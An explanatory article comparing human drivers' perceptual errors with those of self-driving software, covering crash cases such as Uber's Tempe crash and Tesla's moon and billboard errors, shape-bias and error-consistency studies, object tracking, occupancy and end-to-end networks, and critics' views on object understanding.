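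*Does intraocular straylight predict night driving visual performance?* reports that the eye's sensitivity to contrast drops sharply at night and that the risk of a fatal crash rises by 50 per cent, though tiredness and alcohol probably contribute. *Lighting a Path for Autonomous Vehicle Communication* reports that, outside car parks, the most severe pedestrian crashes are three to four times as likely in the dark as in daylight. Even so, an attentive driver in Tempe would have had time to see Elaine Herzberg and respond.

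### Machine errors with and without a human counterpart

The table compares some of the machine errors with the closest human ones.

| Machine error | Closest human error | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Teslas drove into trailers crossing the road | Drivers pull out in front of motorcycles in plain view | The human cases mostly involve small vehicles |
| Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions | Drivers may see a motorcycle and then forget it | Uber's sensors were still detecting the pedestrian |
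| Cruise's software assumed that the hidden front of a bus was still moving | People assume that a hidden object keeps a constant speed | The rear of the bus was in view and slowing |
| Teslas stopped too early for very large stop signs | People expect large objects to arrive too soon | The human error concerns time of arrival |
| Teslas hit vehicles in glare or dust | Drivers miss pedestrians in the dark | A dazzled driver usually knows it |
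| Cars braked for bridges because of radar echoes | None | People have no radar |
| A Tesla displayed the moon as a traffic light | None found | |
| A Tesla stopped for a stop sign on a billboard | None found | |

Human drivers also misidentify objects. From far away, a motorcycle can look like a bicycle or a pedestrian, though drivers can tell it apart by its speed, according to *Analysis of the Relationship between Turning Signal Detection and Motorcycle Driver's Characteristics*. A human driver in Tempe might therefore have been unsure at first what was crossing the road, but could still have predicted its path from its movement.

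There appear to be no published cases of a sober driver stopping for the moon. That is weak evidence that it never happens, because a driver who briefly mistakes the moon for a traffic light leaves no record. Jordan Nelson's car barely slowed, if at all, and the error became known only because the car's screen displayed it. The lack of human cases is stronger evidence that human drivers don't make the billboard error. Andy Weedman's car stopped in the middle of the road, at the same place, on several drives, and other people would notice if human drivers regularly did that.

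### Texture and shape

Crash reports rarely show how a person would have interpreted the same camera image. Researchers have compared people and trained networks more directly by showing them the same pictures.

The best-known of these experiments, reported in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), used 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds, then visual noise for 0.2 seconds. They then had 1.5 seconds to choose one of 16 categories, including car, bicycle and truck. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. The researchers gave the same pictures to four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

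They measured shape bias, which is the share of answers that match the shape, counting only answers that match either the shape or the texture.

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

People still saw the cat with elephant skin as a cat, but ResNet-50 classified it as an elephant. The researchers then trained a new ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless for identifying objects. The new network had a shape bias of 81 per cent. So ResNet-50's design allowed it to use shape, but its original training had not required it to.

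Later models relied more on shape. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. Most had a shape bias between 53 and 74 per cent when choosing from a list of categories. Rewording the question could move one model's shape bias between 49 and 72 per cent. Image generators adapted to classify pictures had already reached the human range. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reports 99 per cent for Google's Imagen, compared with 92 to 99 per cent for individual people.

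*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard vision networks still relied mainly on texture, while those trained with guidance from language relied much more on shape. The test used a modified version of TinyImageNet, a collection of small pictures, so the result may not apply to the largest models. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reported a similar shift towards shape with training modelled on how human vision develops.

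Recent work has also found problems with the test itself. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows pictures in which the supposed texture contains outlines of the object it came from, so a network that answers "elephant" may be responding to an elephant's shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that removing the misleading texture from the background raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as retraining on repainted pictures. If the score measured only how well a network handles shape, changing the background should have made little difference. The original experiment still shows that people and those networks responded differently to the same pictures, but a low score does not prove that a network ignores shape.

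These results also may not apply to cars. The Mobileye device that Nassi, Shams and colleagues tested relied on the shape of road signs and ignored their colour, so a bias towards texture cannot explain why it accepted false signs.

### Whether people and networks fail on the same images

A person and a network can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. To measure this, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a score called error consistency. It shows whether two observers fail on the same images more often than their accuracy alone would predict. The score is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, applied to whether each answer is right or wrong:

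κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong. If their accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

Suppose a person and a network each label 100 road scenes and each gets 80 right. If their errors were unrelated, they would be expected to agree on 68 per cent of the scenes (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they are both right on 70 scenes and both wrong on 10, they agree on 80 per cent, and κ = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. κ would be 1 if they failed on exactly the same 20 scenes, and 0 if they agreed only as often as chance predicts.

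For the pictures with conflicting shapes and textures, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann found an average κ of 0.331 between two people, but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50. Networks agreed with each other much more, with a κ of 0.711 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, which was designed to resemble the primate visual system.

Suppose again that every observer is right on 80 scenes out of 100. A second network would then fail on about 15 of the 20 scenes that the first got wrong, given a κ of 0.711, while a person would fail on only about five of them, given a κ of 0.068. The pictures in the experiment were much stranger than road scenes, so the figures for driving could be very different. But the result suggests that an attentive human supervisor could catch many of a network's errors, and that a second network may be a less independent check than it seems.

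Larger models soon caught up with people in accuracy. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches and blurred photographs. The best models matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the sets, but they still failed on different pictures than people did. Training on more data made the models' errors more like people's on some sets.

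The gap was still there in 2025. *LAION-C* (2025), a newer test with heavily altered pictures, found κ values between 0.15 and 0.45 for models and people. Klein, Meyen and colleagues reanalysed the 2021 results in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) and concluded that people agree more with each other than with models, though many of the differences between individual models were too small to be reliable. They recommend at least 1,000 trials for each observer, because even with 400 the uncertainty in κ spans about 0.2.

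κ is hard to interpret when the network and the person differ in accuracy. If a network makes no errors, its κ with any fallible person is 0, however similar their vision may be. A low κ can therefore mean that the network is more accurate than people.

Some recent models do fail on the same images as people. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes that Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues had shown to ten people. The people were right 71.9 per cent of the time, and 34 of the models did better. The average κ between two people was 0.489. Four models reached or exceeded that level:

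| Model | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |

Newer versions were not always more like people. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.389, well below Opus 4.6. The test used only 80 pictures, so the order of the models is uncertain. Silhouettes are also a favourable test, because older networks had come closer to people on them than on other altered pictures. The result still refutes the general claim that trained networks must fail on different images from people.

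The problem with the moon was working out where things are, which is a different task from recognising a shape. *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026) tested whether models could pick out the spatially inconsistent item among 5 to 26 labelled items. People succeeded 79 to 87 per cent of the time, depending on the number of labels, and GPT-5 only 24 to 38 per cent. OpenAI has released several models since GPT-5, so the gap may now be smaller.

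None of these experiments tested the perception software in a car, and the models that came closest to people are large general-purpose ones.

### Guessing the machine's label

Even when a network mislabels a picture in a way that no person would, people may be able to see why. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this with "fooling" images, abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. In the first experiment, 200 people viewed 48 of these patterns and guessed which of two labels the network had given each one. They were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

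In a later experiment, participants answered the question "What is this?" by choosing from all 48 labels. Ninety per cent of them agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a better guide to machine errors than researchers had assumed.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement. The 90 per cent figure is the share of people who did better than chance, even if only slightly. On average, participants chose the network's label for about 10 per cent of the patterns, compared with 2 per cent by chance. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels agreed with the network on half of the patterns or more.

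How often people agreed with the network also depended heavily on the other labels offered. Dujmović and colleagues showed people ten of the patterns with four labels each. When the three wrong labels were random, people picked the network's label 49.8 per cent of the time. When the wrong labels shared obvious features with the pattern, this fell to 28.5 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected by chance. One pattern, which the network labelled a volcano, contained a glowing orange curve that would fit a lighter, a missile or a table lamp equally well. People could only narrow down the possibilities, although the network was more than 99 per cent confident in its labels.

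Both findings help explain how people react to the driving errors. Anyone who hears that a Tesla displayed traffic lights while facing the Coop flags can guess that the round red letters were responsible, but a human driver would not necessarily have made the same mistake.

### What a fair comparison requires

A difference in behaviour does not always reflect a difference in ability. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) explains this using a distinction from linguistics and psychology between competence, which is what a system knows or can do in principle, and performance, which is what it does in a particular test. For example, infants drop toys without seeming to expect them to fall, but they look longer at a puppet show in which an object floats without support, so they know something about falling objects that they do not show when handling toys.

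Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer:

- limit the machine as people are limited, for example by blurring its input as the eye does;
- limit people as the machine is limited, for example by giving them a brief look and a fixed list of labels;
- adapt the task to each, so that neither has to work with material chosen to suit the other.

The third suggestion has already changed one conclusion. Researchers used people to select small pieces of pictures, and found that people's ability to recognise the object dropped suddenly when a piece shrank below a critical size, while networks' ability declined gradually. This looked like a fundamental difference. When others used networks to select the pieces, the networks showed the same sudden drop.

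Firestone accepts that some differences may be deep. One example is a study in which nine networks scored at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, an easy task for people. The researchers attributed this to the networks' one-way design, which has no feedback from later stages to earlier ones. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, later questioned whether visual reasoning tasks require feedback.

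The same standard applies when people seem to do badly. In the silhouette experiment, 34 of the 45 models were more accurate than people, possibly in part because people saw each picture for only a fraction of a second, while the models had no such limit.

Camera resolution could explain some of the driving errors. A camera that spreads 1,280 pixels over 50 degrees has about 26 pixels per degree, while a person with 20/20 vision can distinguish about 60 details per degree at the centre of their gaze. At 100 metres, the person can therefore read a 30-inch stop sign, but its letters are too small to read in the camera's image.

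A fair test of the Burger King error would therefore show people the camera's image of the distant logo and ask whether it is a stop sign. If people also mistook the logo for one, the error would be largely due to the camera; otherwise, the network or its training would be the more likely cause. Nobody appears to have published such a test. This test would be less useful for the billboard, because Weedman's car continued to treat the picture as a real sign as it got closer.

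Cameras also have some advantages over human drivers. A camera can record the whole scene at roughly uniform resolution, while human vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze. It also keeps recording when a driver would be tired or looking at a phone.

Motion matters more when the moon could be mistaken for a yellow traffic light. A single photograph of a yellow disc above a dark road might fool many people, but a driver sees the disc for several seconds, and it does not grow as a real traffic light would. *Action ability modulates time-to-collision judgments* lists evidence that animals including crabs, locusts, monkeys and people respond to looming, the expansion of an approaching surface in the field of view. A person can therefore notice that something is getting closer without calculating its distance.

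If a network processes one frame at a time, comparing it with a driver is unfair, because the driver has information the network lacks. A fair test would show the network and the driver the same input, either a single frame or a video. If the network still labelled the moon a traffic light after training on video, that would be better evidence that it lacks an ability. Tesla has not published enough about its 2021 software to show which comparison would have been fair.

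In the Tempe case, a person would probably have described Herzberg as someone pushing a bicycle, but Uber's software had to choose from four labels that did not include this. People given only those labels and a few lidar points might waver too. The software also discarded her earlier positions, a separate fault that a longer list of labels would not have fixed.

Firestone's distinction concerns what an error reveals about a system and does not excuse the error. A car that brakes for a logo because its camera is too coarse is just as dangerous to the driver behind. But the distinction helps engineers decide whether to replace the camera, retrain the network or rewrite a rule.

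Comparisons can also make people seem better than they are. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", judging other minds against an inflated idea of human ability. Comparing a driving system with an alert, sober driver in daylight makes this mistake if the claim is about human drivers in general. The supervisors in several of the fatal crashes were distracted, and one was impaired by alcohol.

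### How much the word "never" can bear

Showing that human drivers never make a particular mistake would take an enormous amount of evidence. Suppose 1,000 people, each with ten years of driving experience, all said that they had never stopped for a picture of a stop sign. Even if they remembered perfectly, the true rate could be as high as 3 such stops per 10,000 drivers a year, at 95 per cent confidence, or 60,000 a year in a country with 200 million drivers. No survey of this kind seems to exist, and drivers would probably forget many brief mistakes.

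There is better evidence that human drivers and driving systems make a different mix of errors. The well-documented human errors are mostly failures to notice something or misjudgements of its speed. Driving systems make these errors too, but they also brake for bridges and treat pictures of signs as real. Their errors are also more likely to repeat, because every car with the same software has the same weakness. A second Waymo car hit the same towed pickup minutes after the first. A human driver might brake once for a stop sign on a billboard, but would be unlikely to do it again at the same place the next day.

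## Designs that keep track of objects over time

Engineers have several ways to make driving software keep track of an object, even when the object is hidden or its classification is uncertain. The oldest is a hand-written tracker. Newer designs use a trained network instead, and some of these no longer produce a list of objects.

### How a tracker follows one person

A tracker repeats a short cycle whenever new detections arrive. Suppose it does this ten times a second and is tracking a pedestrian who is 4 metres from the kerb and crossing the road at 1.5 metres a second.

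1. The tracker predicts her next position. She should move 15 centimetres in a tenth of a second, which puts her at 4.15 metres.
2. It matches new detections to the prediction. The detector has found people at 4.25 metres and at 7 metres. The tracker accepts only detections within, say, a metre of the prediction, so it picks the first. With several tracks, it chooses the pairs that give the smallest total distance.
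3. It updates the track. The detection is 10 centimetres beyond the prediction. If new measurements have a weight of 0.4, the tracker moves its estimate by 4 centimetres, to 4.19 metres, and raises her estimated speed slightly.
4. If nothing matches, it keeps the prediction and carries on. It deletes the track only after a set number of misses.

Keeping a track through missed detections gives the software a crude form of object permanence. If a van hides a pedestrian for 1.2 seconds while she walks at 1.5 metres per second, the tracker misses 12 detections. A tracker that deletes tracks after five misses will register her as a new person with no speed estimate when she reappears. One that allows 20 misses will predict her position 1.8 metres further on and match her to her existing track.

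Waiting longer before dropping an undetected object increases the risk of other errors. If the estimated speed is wrong by half a metre per second, the predicted position is off by 0.6 metres after 1.2 seconds and by 2 metres after four. The tracker then has to accept matches from a wider area and may attach the track to the wrong object. A tracker that tolerates 20 missed detections also keeps a false object for two seconds after the detector stops reporting it.

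None of these steps needs a label. Some trackers match only detections that have the same label, which stops them from matching a pedestrian to a lorry but breaks the track whenever the label changes. Uber's revised software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed.

### Averaging the labels

If the software keeps the same track when an object's label changes, it can combine the labels along that track. Suppose a network gives a distant object the probabilities below and assigns the remainder to "vehicle".

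| Frame | Probability of "bicycle" | Label from this frame alone | Average of up to five latest frames | Label from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | Bicycle | 0.70 | Bicycle |
| 2 | 0.40 | Vehicle | 0.55 | Bicycle |
| 3 | 0.65 | Bicycle | 0.58 | Bicycle |
| 4 | 0.45 | Vehicle | 0.55 | Bicycle |
| 5 | 0.70 | Bicycle | 0.58 | Bicycle |
| 6 | 0.40 | Vehicle | 0.52 | Bicycle |

Frame by frame, the label changes five times in half a second. The averaged label does not change at all.

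Averaging also delays corrections. Suppose the network has been assigning "bicycle" a probability of 0.1 and then, with a better view, assigns it 0.9. The average of five frames is 0.42 after two of the new frames and 0.58 after three, so the label changes two frames, or 0.2 seconds, later than it would without averaging. At 45 miles an hour, the car covers 4 metres in that time. Averaging over 20 frames would give a steadier label but increase the delay to one second, or 20 metres.

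Averaging over frames doesn't correct a mistake that the network makes in every frame, as it may have done with the moon and the billboard. Averaging might not have saved Elaine Herzberg either, because a steady "vehicle" label would still have led Uber's software to predict that she would move along the lane. A planner could instead keep the probability of every label and slow down if any likely label implies that the object will be in the car's path.

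### What unstable perception costs

*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) measured the effect of broken tracks in simulation. The simulated car had a lidar, a trained detector, a simple tracker and two hand-written controllers, for emergency braking and cruise control. With normal perception, it followed another car on a highway without any collisions. When the researchers deleted the car ahead from the detections for more than 0.4 seconds, the simulated car crashed in 27.3 per cent of runs.

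The crashes happened after the car ahead had reappeared. The controller treated it as a new object and started estimating the danger from scratch, which delayed braking by an average of 0.6 seconds. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels 17 metres in that time. A tracker that kept predicting the missing car's position would have avoided at least some of this delay.

Flicker, in which detections came and went in alternate frames, made the car lurch between braking and accelerating in 52.4 per cent of runs.

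Ganiuly and colleagues also tested simple remedies. Requiring an object to appear in three consecutive frames before emergency braking cut false emergency stops by 63.7 per cent. Slowing the car whenever perception became unstable cut highway collisions from 27.3 to 9.4 per cent of runs, but added 6.8 per cent to travel time. This supports the argument that Uber's car should have slowed while its label for Herzberg was unsettled, although the simulation concerned missing detections rather than labels that changed.

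The researchers inserted these errors to imitate attacks on lidar, so the results show what a gap can cause but not how often gaps occur in real cars. They do not report how many runs the 27.3 per cent is based on. Their controllers were also deliberately simple, and a commercial system may perform better.

Kaul and colleagues approached the cost from the other side, starting with errors that detectors made on recorded drives. Standard tracking scores give the same penalty for missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane as for missing a car 10 metres ahead. Kaul and colleagues instead calculated the braking that each error would demand. For a stationary phantom, the formula comes down to

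braking = *v*² ÷ (2 × (*R* − 0.3*v*))

where *v* is the car's speed, *R* is the distance to the phantom and 0.3 seconds is the system's reaction time. A car travelling at 15 metres a second towards a phantom 40 metres ahead would have to brake at 3.2 metres per second squared. Multiplying the average braking by the phantom's duration gives the speed lost for nothing, and the study counts 2.5 metres a second or more as critical. For a missed object, the score is the hardest braking needed at any moment of the miss, and 4 metres per second squared is critical.

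Duration strongly affects the score in this scheme. A phantom that required braking of only 1.46 metres per second squared but lasted 12 seconds scored 17.5 metres per second, while one that required 6.4 metres per second squared but lasted 1.5 seconds scored 9.5.

The same effect can reverse the ranking of two systems. On the nuScenes recordings, AB3DMOT produced fewer phantom cars than CenterPoint, another lidar system, but the total speed lost to them would have been 50% higher because they lasted longer. On a second set of recordings, however, CenterPoint's total was higher.

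The scores probably exaggerate the danger. The study's first filter rates an error as critical if a collision is physically possible, regardless of lanes, and about 90 per cent of the missed cars it rated critical on nuScenes were outside the vehicle's path. A stricter geometric test cut the critical misses from 2,946 to 47 and the critical phantoms from 12,562 to 99.

They also do not measure stability directly. A phantom that vanishes and returns under a new identity counts as two, so a flickering phantom can stay below the critical level when a steady one would exceed it. Tesla and Waymo do not appear to publish how often their tracks break or their labels change.

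### Networks with a memory

A hand-written tracker receives only the boxes a network has already drawn, so it cannot recover what the network left out. Tesla addressed this by putting the memory inside the network.

At a company presentation in August 2021, Andrej Karpathy explained why Tesla had changed its networks. The earlier networks processed each camera image separately, and engineers wrote C++ code to join the results across cameras and over time. That code was extremely hard to tune. A single vehicle could also span five of the car's eight cameras, and none captured all of it.

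The new network took in images from all eight cameras at once and worked out positions in the space around the car. It also stored features, which are the numbers a network computes from an image, in two queues. One queue gained an entry about every 27 milliseconds, and the other gained one each time the car had travelled a fixed distance.

The second queue stores things the car passed a while ago. It is based on distance, so it does not change while the car stands still. A time-based queue with 100 entries, for example, would cover only 2.7 seconds, and a car waiting at a red light would soon lose its record of the turn arrow it had driven over before stopping.

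One version of the memory was a grid laid over the road. The network updated the squares that were near the car and in the cameras' view, and it could learn to leave a square unchanged while another vehicle blocked the view. In one of Karpathy's clips, a passing car briefly hid two others. The network with memory kept track of both cars, while a network that used single frames placed them badly when they were half hidden and lost them when they were fully hidden.

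The clip shows that a trained network can keep track of an object through a short gap. But Tesla chose the clip, and Karpathy gave no figures for how often the network failed to do this. Learned memory is also harder to adjust. An engineer can quickly raise a tracker's limit from five missed frames to 20, but has to retrain a network to change what it retains.

### A train drawn as a string of trucks

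Tracking objects over time does not help much if the software has no suitable category for them. In January 2025, a driver waiting at a railway crossing filmed a Tesla Model Y's screen as a train went by. According to Futurism, the display showed the train first as semi-trailers and then as a line of absurdly long cars, which grew, flickered in and out, and sometimes appeared off the track.

Jalopnik's *Tesla Autopilot Duped Into Thinking Trains Are Actually Big Cars* describes videos going back to 2023 in which Teslas displayed trains as rows of pickup trucks. Elon Musk had already agreed that the display needed fixing after an earlier clip of a freight train, according to Ali's *Tesla Vision renders cargo train bogies as semi-trucks on the center display*. Musk also called it a "fair point" when a follower suggested a hand-written rule that would redraw large trucks as a train if the map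 showed a railway there.

Tesla's display at the time worked like most others in the industry. The driving software sent it boxes and class labels, and the display showed a ready-made 3D model for each label. If the list of labels has no "train", the software has to give a goods wagon another label, and "truck" is the closest match. The display could also have shown trucks because it had no 3D model of a train, even if the driving software had detected the train correctly. A missing model would not explain the flickering and stretching, which suggest that the boxes were changing too.

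Trains are also hard to track. Suppose a train's wagons repeat every 18 metres, it is moving at 15 metres a second, and detections drop out for 0.8 seconds. Each wagon moves 12 metres in that time, so the next wagon back is now only 6 metres behind where the first was last detected. A tracker that picks the nearest detection will match the second wagon to the first and record it as rolling backwards, while one that predicts the motion will match the wagons correctly.

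A Tesla's screen is an imperfect guide to how the car will drive. *All Tesla FSD Visualizations and What They Mean*, published by Not Tesla App, cautions that the drawings do not correspond one-to-one with what the car can detect and use. "Truck" is also a good enough label for a train when the car is waiting at a crossing, since it must not drive into either.

Tesla kept adding categories. Its 2025.38 software added trams, fire trucks, golf carts and wheelchairs, among others, according to TeslaMagz's *Tesla software rollout brings new 3D icons and mapping*. Each addition fixes one gap, but the list will never cover everything on the road.

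### Filled space without names

An occupancy network does not need a list of object categories. In *CVPR'22 WAD Keynote*, Elluswamy (2022), Tesla's director of Autopilot software, described a network that divides the space around the car into small blocks and estimates the probability that each is filled. It uses images from all eight cameras and runs in 10 milliseconds, faster than the cameras deliver new images. Tesla's older method also set a fixed rectangle for each category of object, according to a summary by 42HOW (2022), whereas filled blocks can follow any shape, including a load that sticks out of the side of a truck.

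Tesla at first meant its occupancy network to cover only fixed things such as walls and trees, because another network handled moving objects. This division failed with a pickup truck that looked like a fence. The second network detected the pickup as a truck while it was moving, but stopped counting it as a moving object after it had stood at a traffic light for several minutes. Tesla's software lost the pickup, which was in full view throughout, because the truck's category was uncertain. Tesla then made the occupancy network cover both fixed and moving objects.

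The network also has to estimate how the filled space is moving. Suppose one car is following another at 65 miles an hour, 40 metres behind. If the following car's software treats the filled space ahead as stationary, it will calculate a collision in 1.4 seconds and brake hard. It has no reason to brake if it estimates that the space is moving forward at the same speed. Tesla's network makes this estimate, which Elluswamy called occupancy flow, by comparing features from several moments.

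This design would suit some of the worst cases. In Tempe, software that detected filled space moving towards the car's lane could have braked without determining whether the object was a bicycle. A trailer across the road also fills space, even if the network gives it a low score for "truck". But the network still has to detect that the space is filled. It does this by giving each block of space a probability and comparing that with a threshold, so false alarms and misses remain.

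A map of filled blocks also does not identify the objects that fill them, so if two people walk side by side and then part, it does not record which is which. The software also needs some estimate of what the car would hit, and Waymo's software got this wrong in the Phoenix alley. Elluswamy accepted that extra categories can help the car decide how to respond.

This limit is clearest at railway crossings, where the track is usually still empty when the lights start to flash, so a car that responds only to occupied space has no reason to stop. A Cybertruck owner quoted by Torque News had to intervene at the last minute at a crossing, and noticed that the screen showed railway wagons as trucks and SUVs and did not show the crossing's signals.

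### From cameras to steering in one network

Tesla has since moved away from passing such a map between stages. It introduced its end-to-end network in version 12 of Full Self-Driving and has gradually removed the intermediate outputs that engineers had specified, according to TMTPost's *四大工程秘密* ("Four engineering secrets"), a Chinese trade article from November 2026.

The article describes version 15, which reached its first owners that month. An encoder turns the camera video and the car's motion into features 18 times a second. These features cover depth, outlines, movement and the path of a pedestrian briefly hidden behind the car in front. A driving model with about 3 billion parameters then converts them into steering, acceleration and braking. Tesla trained the encoder on millions of internet videos as well as its own recordings to help it better handle things nobody had labelled.

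An end-to-end network doesn't necessarily have a rule like Uber's that discards an object's earlier positions when its label changes, but it isn't guaranteed to have learned to keep them. Tesla claims that version 15 of FSD reduced critical interventions by drivers 25-fold, but Nedelea notes in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the company does not say how far the previous version drove between interventions. The figure also reflects every change in the new version, so it could not isolate the effect of better memory.

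The previous version still had trouble with trains. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (2026) reports that in August 2026, a Tesla running version 14.3.7 failed to stop at a crossing with flashing lights and nearly drove into a passing train before the driver braked. It was at least the third such case the site had documented that year. Bloomberg Government's *NHTSA Raises Issue of Tesla FSD Failing at Rail Crossings* (2025) reported that NHTSA had raised the problem with Tesla by September 2025. Public information does not show whether the network failed to detect the lights, failed to detect the train, or detected both and chose the wrong action.

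Tesla also trains networks to generate scenes. One of them, which runs in its data centres, takes a series of driving actions and produces matching video for all eight cameras. Engineers can use it to replay a rare hazard from another angle or to see how the driving model handles the results of its own decisions. This kind of simulator must also keep track of hidden objects, because if a simulated pedestrian walks behind a van and never comes out, the driving model may learn that hidden people disappear.

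### Models that reason in words

Other developers have brought language into driving models. Waymo's EMMA, a research model from 2024, is built on a general-purpose language model and writes out the car's path as text. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, from 2025, produces written reasons along with a path. The appeal is that such a model might apply general knowledge learned from text and pictures to a scene missing from its driving data. For example, it might have learned that trains cannot swerve, or that traffic lights on the back of a truck do not direct traffic.

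Despite its general knowledge, EMMA had little to help it track an object that was out of sight for several seconds, because it could take in only a few frames at a time and used neither lidar nor radar.

General-purpose models have had mixed results on still pictures, so it is unclear how driving models built on them would handle strange scenes. The question of whether "aspects of world models and common sense" can emerge from end-to-end training still appeared in slides from a 2025 talk at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

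### Finding the fault afterwards

The NTSB was able to explain the Tempe crash because Uber's software had logged a label and a predicted path for each moment. An end-to-end network does not have to produce either. After a crash, investigators would have the video, the car's actions and many features that nobody can read directly, so the same error could be much harder to find.

Tesla's new display may also make errors harder for owners to notice. Jordan Nelson noticed that the system had mistaken the moon for a traffic light because the screen drew one. In version 15, a separate network with about 1 billion parameters generates a realistic view of the street from the encoder's features. If the driving model responded to the moon as if it were a traffic light, the screen might show the moon.

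The driving model and the network that generates the screen display receive the same features but can use them differently. A pothole on the screen shows that the features contained it, but not that the driving model used that information. TMTPost therefore goes too far when it concludes from the shared features that the driving model has recognised whatever appears on the screen.

A steady picture is also weak evidence that the system tracks objects steadily. The display network starts each new picture from the previous one, with some noise added, and this alone keeps the view consistent. Anderson (2026) observed in *Tesla's FSD Update Looks Like Something Out Of A Video Game* that kerbs and lane markings still sometimes "morph and shift", but the display network alone could cause this.

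Elluswamy has said that engineers can probe Tesla's end-to-end system for its reasoning and its three-dimensional understanding. A probe might be a small network trained to read a pedestrian's position from the driving model's features. Like the display, it can show that the features contained the information, but not that the driving model used it. A language model's written explanations have a similar weakness, because a plausible explanation may have played no part in the steering.

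Changing the input is a better test. Investigators could replay the recorded video many times, altering one thing in each run, such as removing the bicycle or hiding the pedestrian for half a second, and compare the paths that the network plans. If the car no longer yields to the pedestrian after she is briefly hidden, the network has failed to keep track of her, whatever its features contain. This test requires the exact version of the network that was driving and realistic edits to the video. For now, an outside investigator would need the manufacturer's help to get the network and probably to make the edits.

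## Whether the errors show a lack of object understanding

Some researchers think the odd errors all occur because the software does not know what the things around the car are. On this view, better tracking and larger networks will remove some errors, but new ones will keep appearing until the software has that knowledge.

### The critics' case

The argument is that anyone who knew what a billboard was would not stop for a stop sign printed on one, so a car that stops must lack that knowledge. On this view, training on more pictures of billboards may correct this error without supplying the knowledge, so the car will make similar errors whenever it encounters something its training did not cover.

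In *AI's challenge of understanding the world*, Melanie Mitchell (2023), a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, cited Andy Weedman's billboard and called such errors "failures of understanding", because the car recognised the stop sign but not its context. She argued that people predict what will happen in new situations using internal models of the world, which represent the causes of events and not only which things tend to occur together. AI systems, she argued, seemed to lack such models.

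Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, has argued since at least 2016 that driving systems do well in common situations and badly in rare ones. A person who has seen very few parades can still reason that it is best to stop and wait for one to pass, while a trained network depends on similar examples. In August 2023, after a driverless car got stuck in concrete, Marcus wrote in *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t earned their stripes* that however much data developers use, "there's always something new".

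Marcus has since developed the point about internal models in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (June 2025), where he defined a world model as a "persistent, stable, updatable" internal record of a set of things. He gave the object files of Kahneman and Treisman as a simple example, and argued that language models and video generators have nothing like them. His evidence, such as chatbots making illegal chess moves, comes from models that have since been replaced, and none of it involves cars.

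In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked in AI for 50 years, describes a delivery to his house on a steep San Francisco street. The load was nine feet long and stuck out past the truck. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze by. Brooks walked towards it until it backed up, but it tried twice more before turning around, probably with help from a remote operator. He writes that any human driver would have realised that the truck would eventually leave uphill, and would have turned around.

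The car backed away from Brooks, so it must have detected him. He thought it had not detected the delivery driver, but he did not have the car's data. The car's clearest failure was that it did not infer why the truck was there, which requires knowledge of deliveries as well as objects.

Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's autonomy and robotics center, is more concerned with unpredictability. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), she said that neural networks can answer the same question differently each time, which makes chatbots creative but is dangerous in transport. The comparison is loose because a chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random, while a detector normally returns the same result when given the same image twice.

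Her test results are more direct evidence. Her team drove cars in hands-free mode towards an inflatable dummy at 40 miles an hour about 200 times, and found that one system on the market could not reliably detect a pedestrian. Pedestrians are common in training data, so unfamiliarity does not explain this failure, unless the dummy differed too much from a real person.

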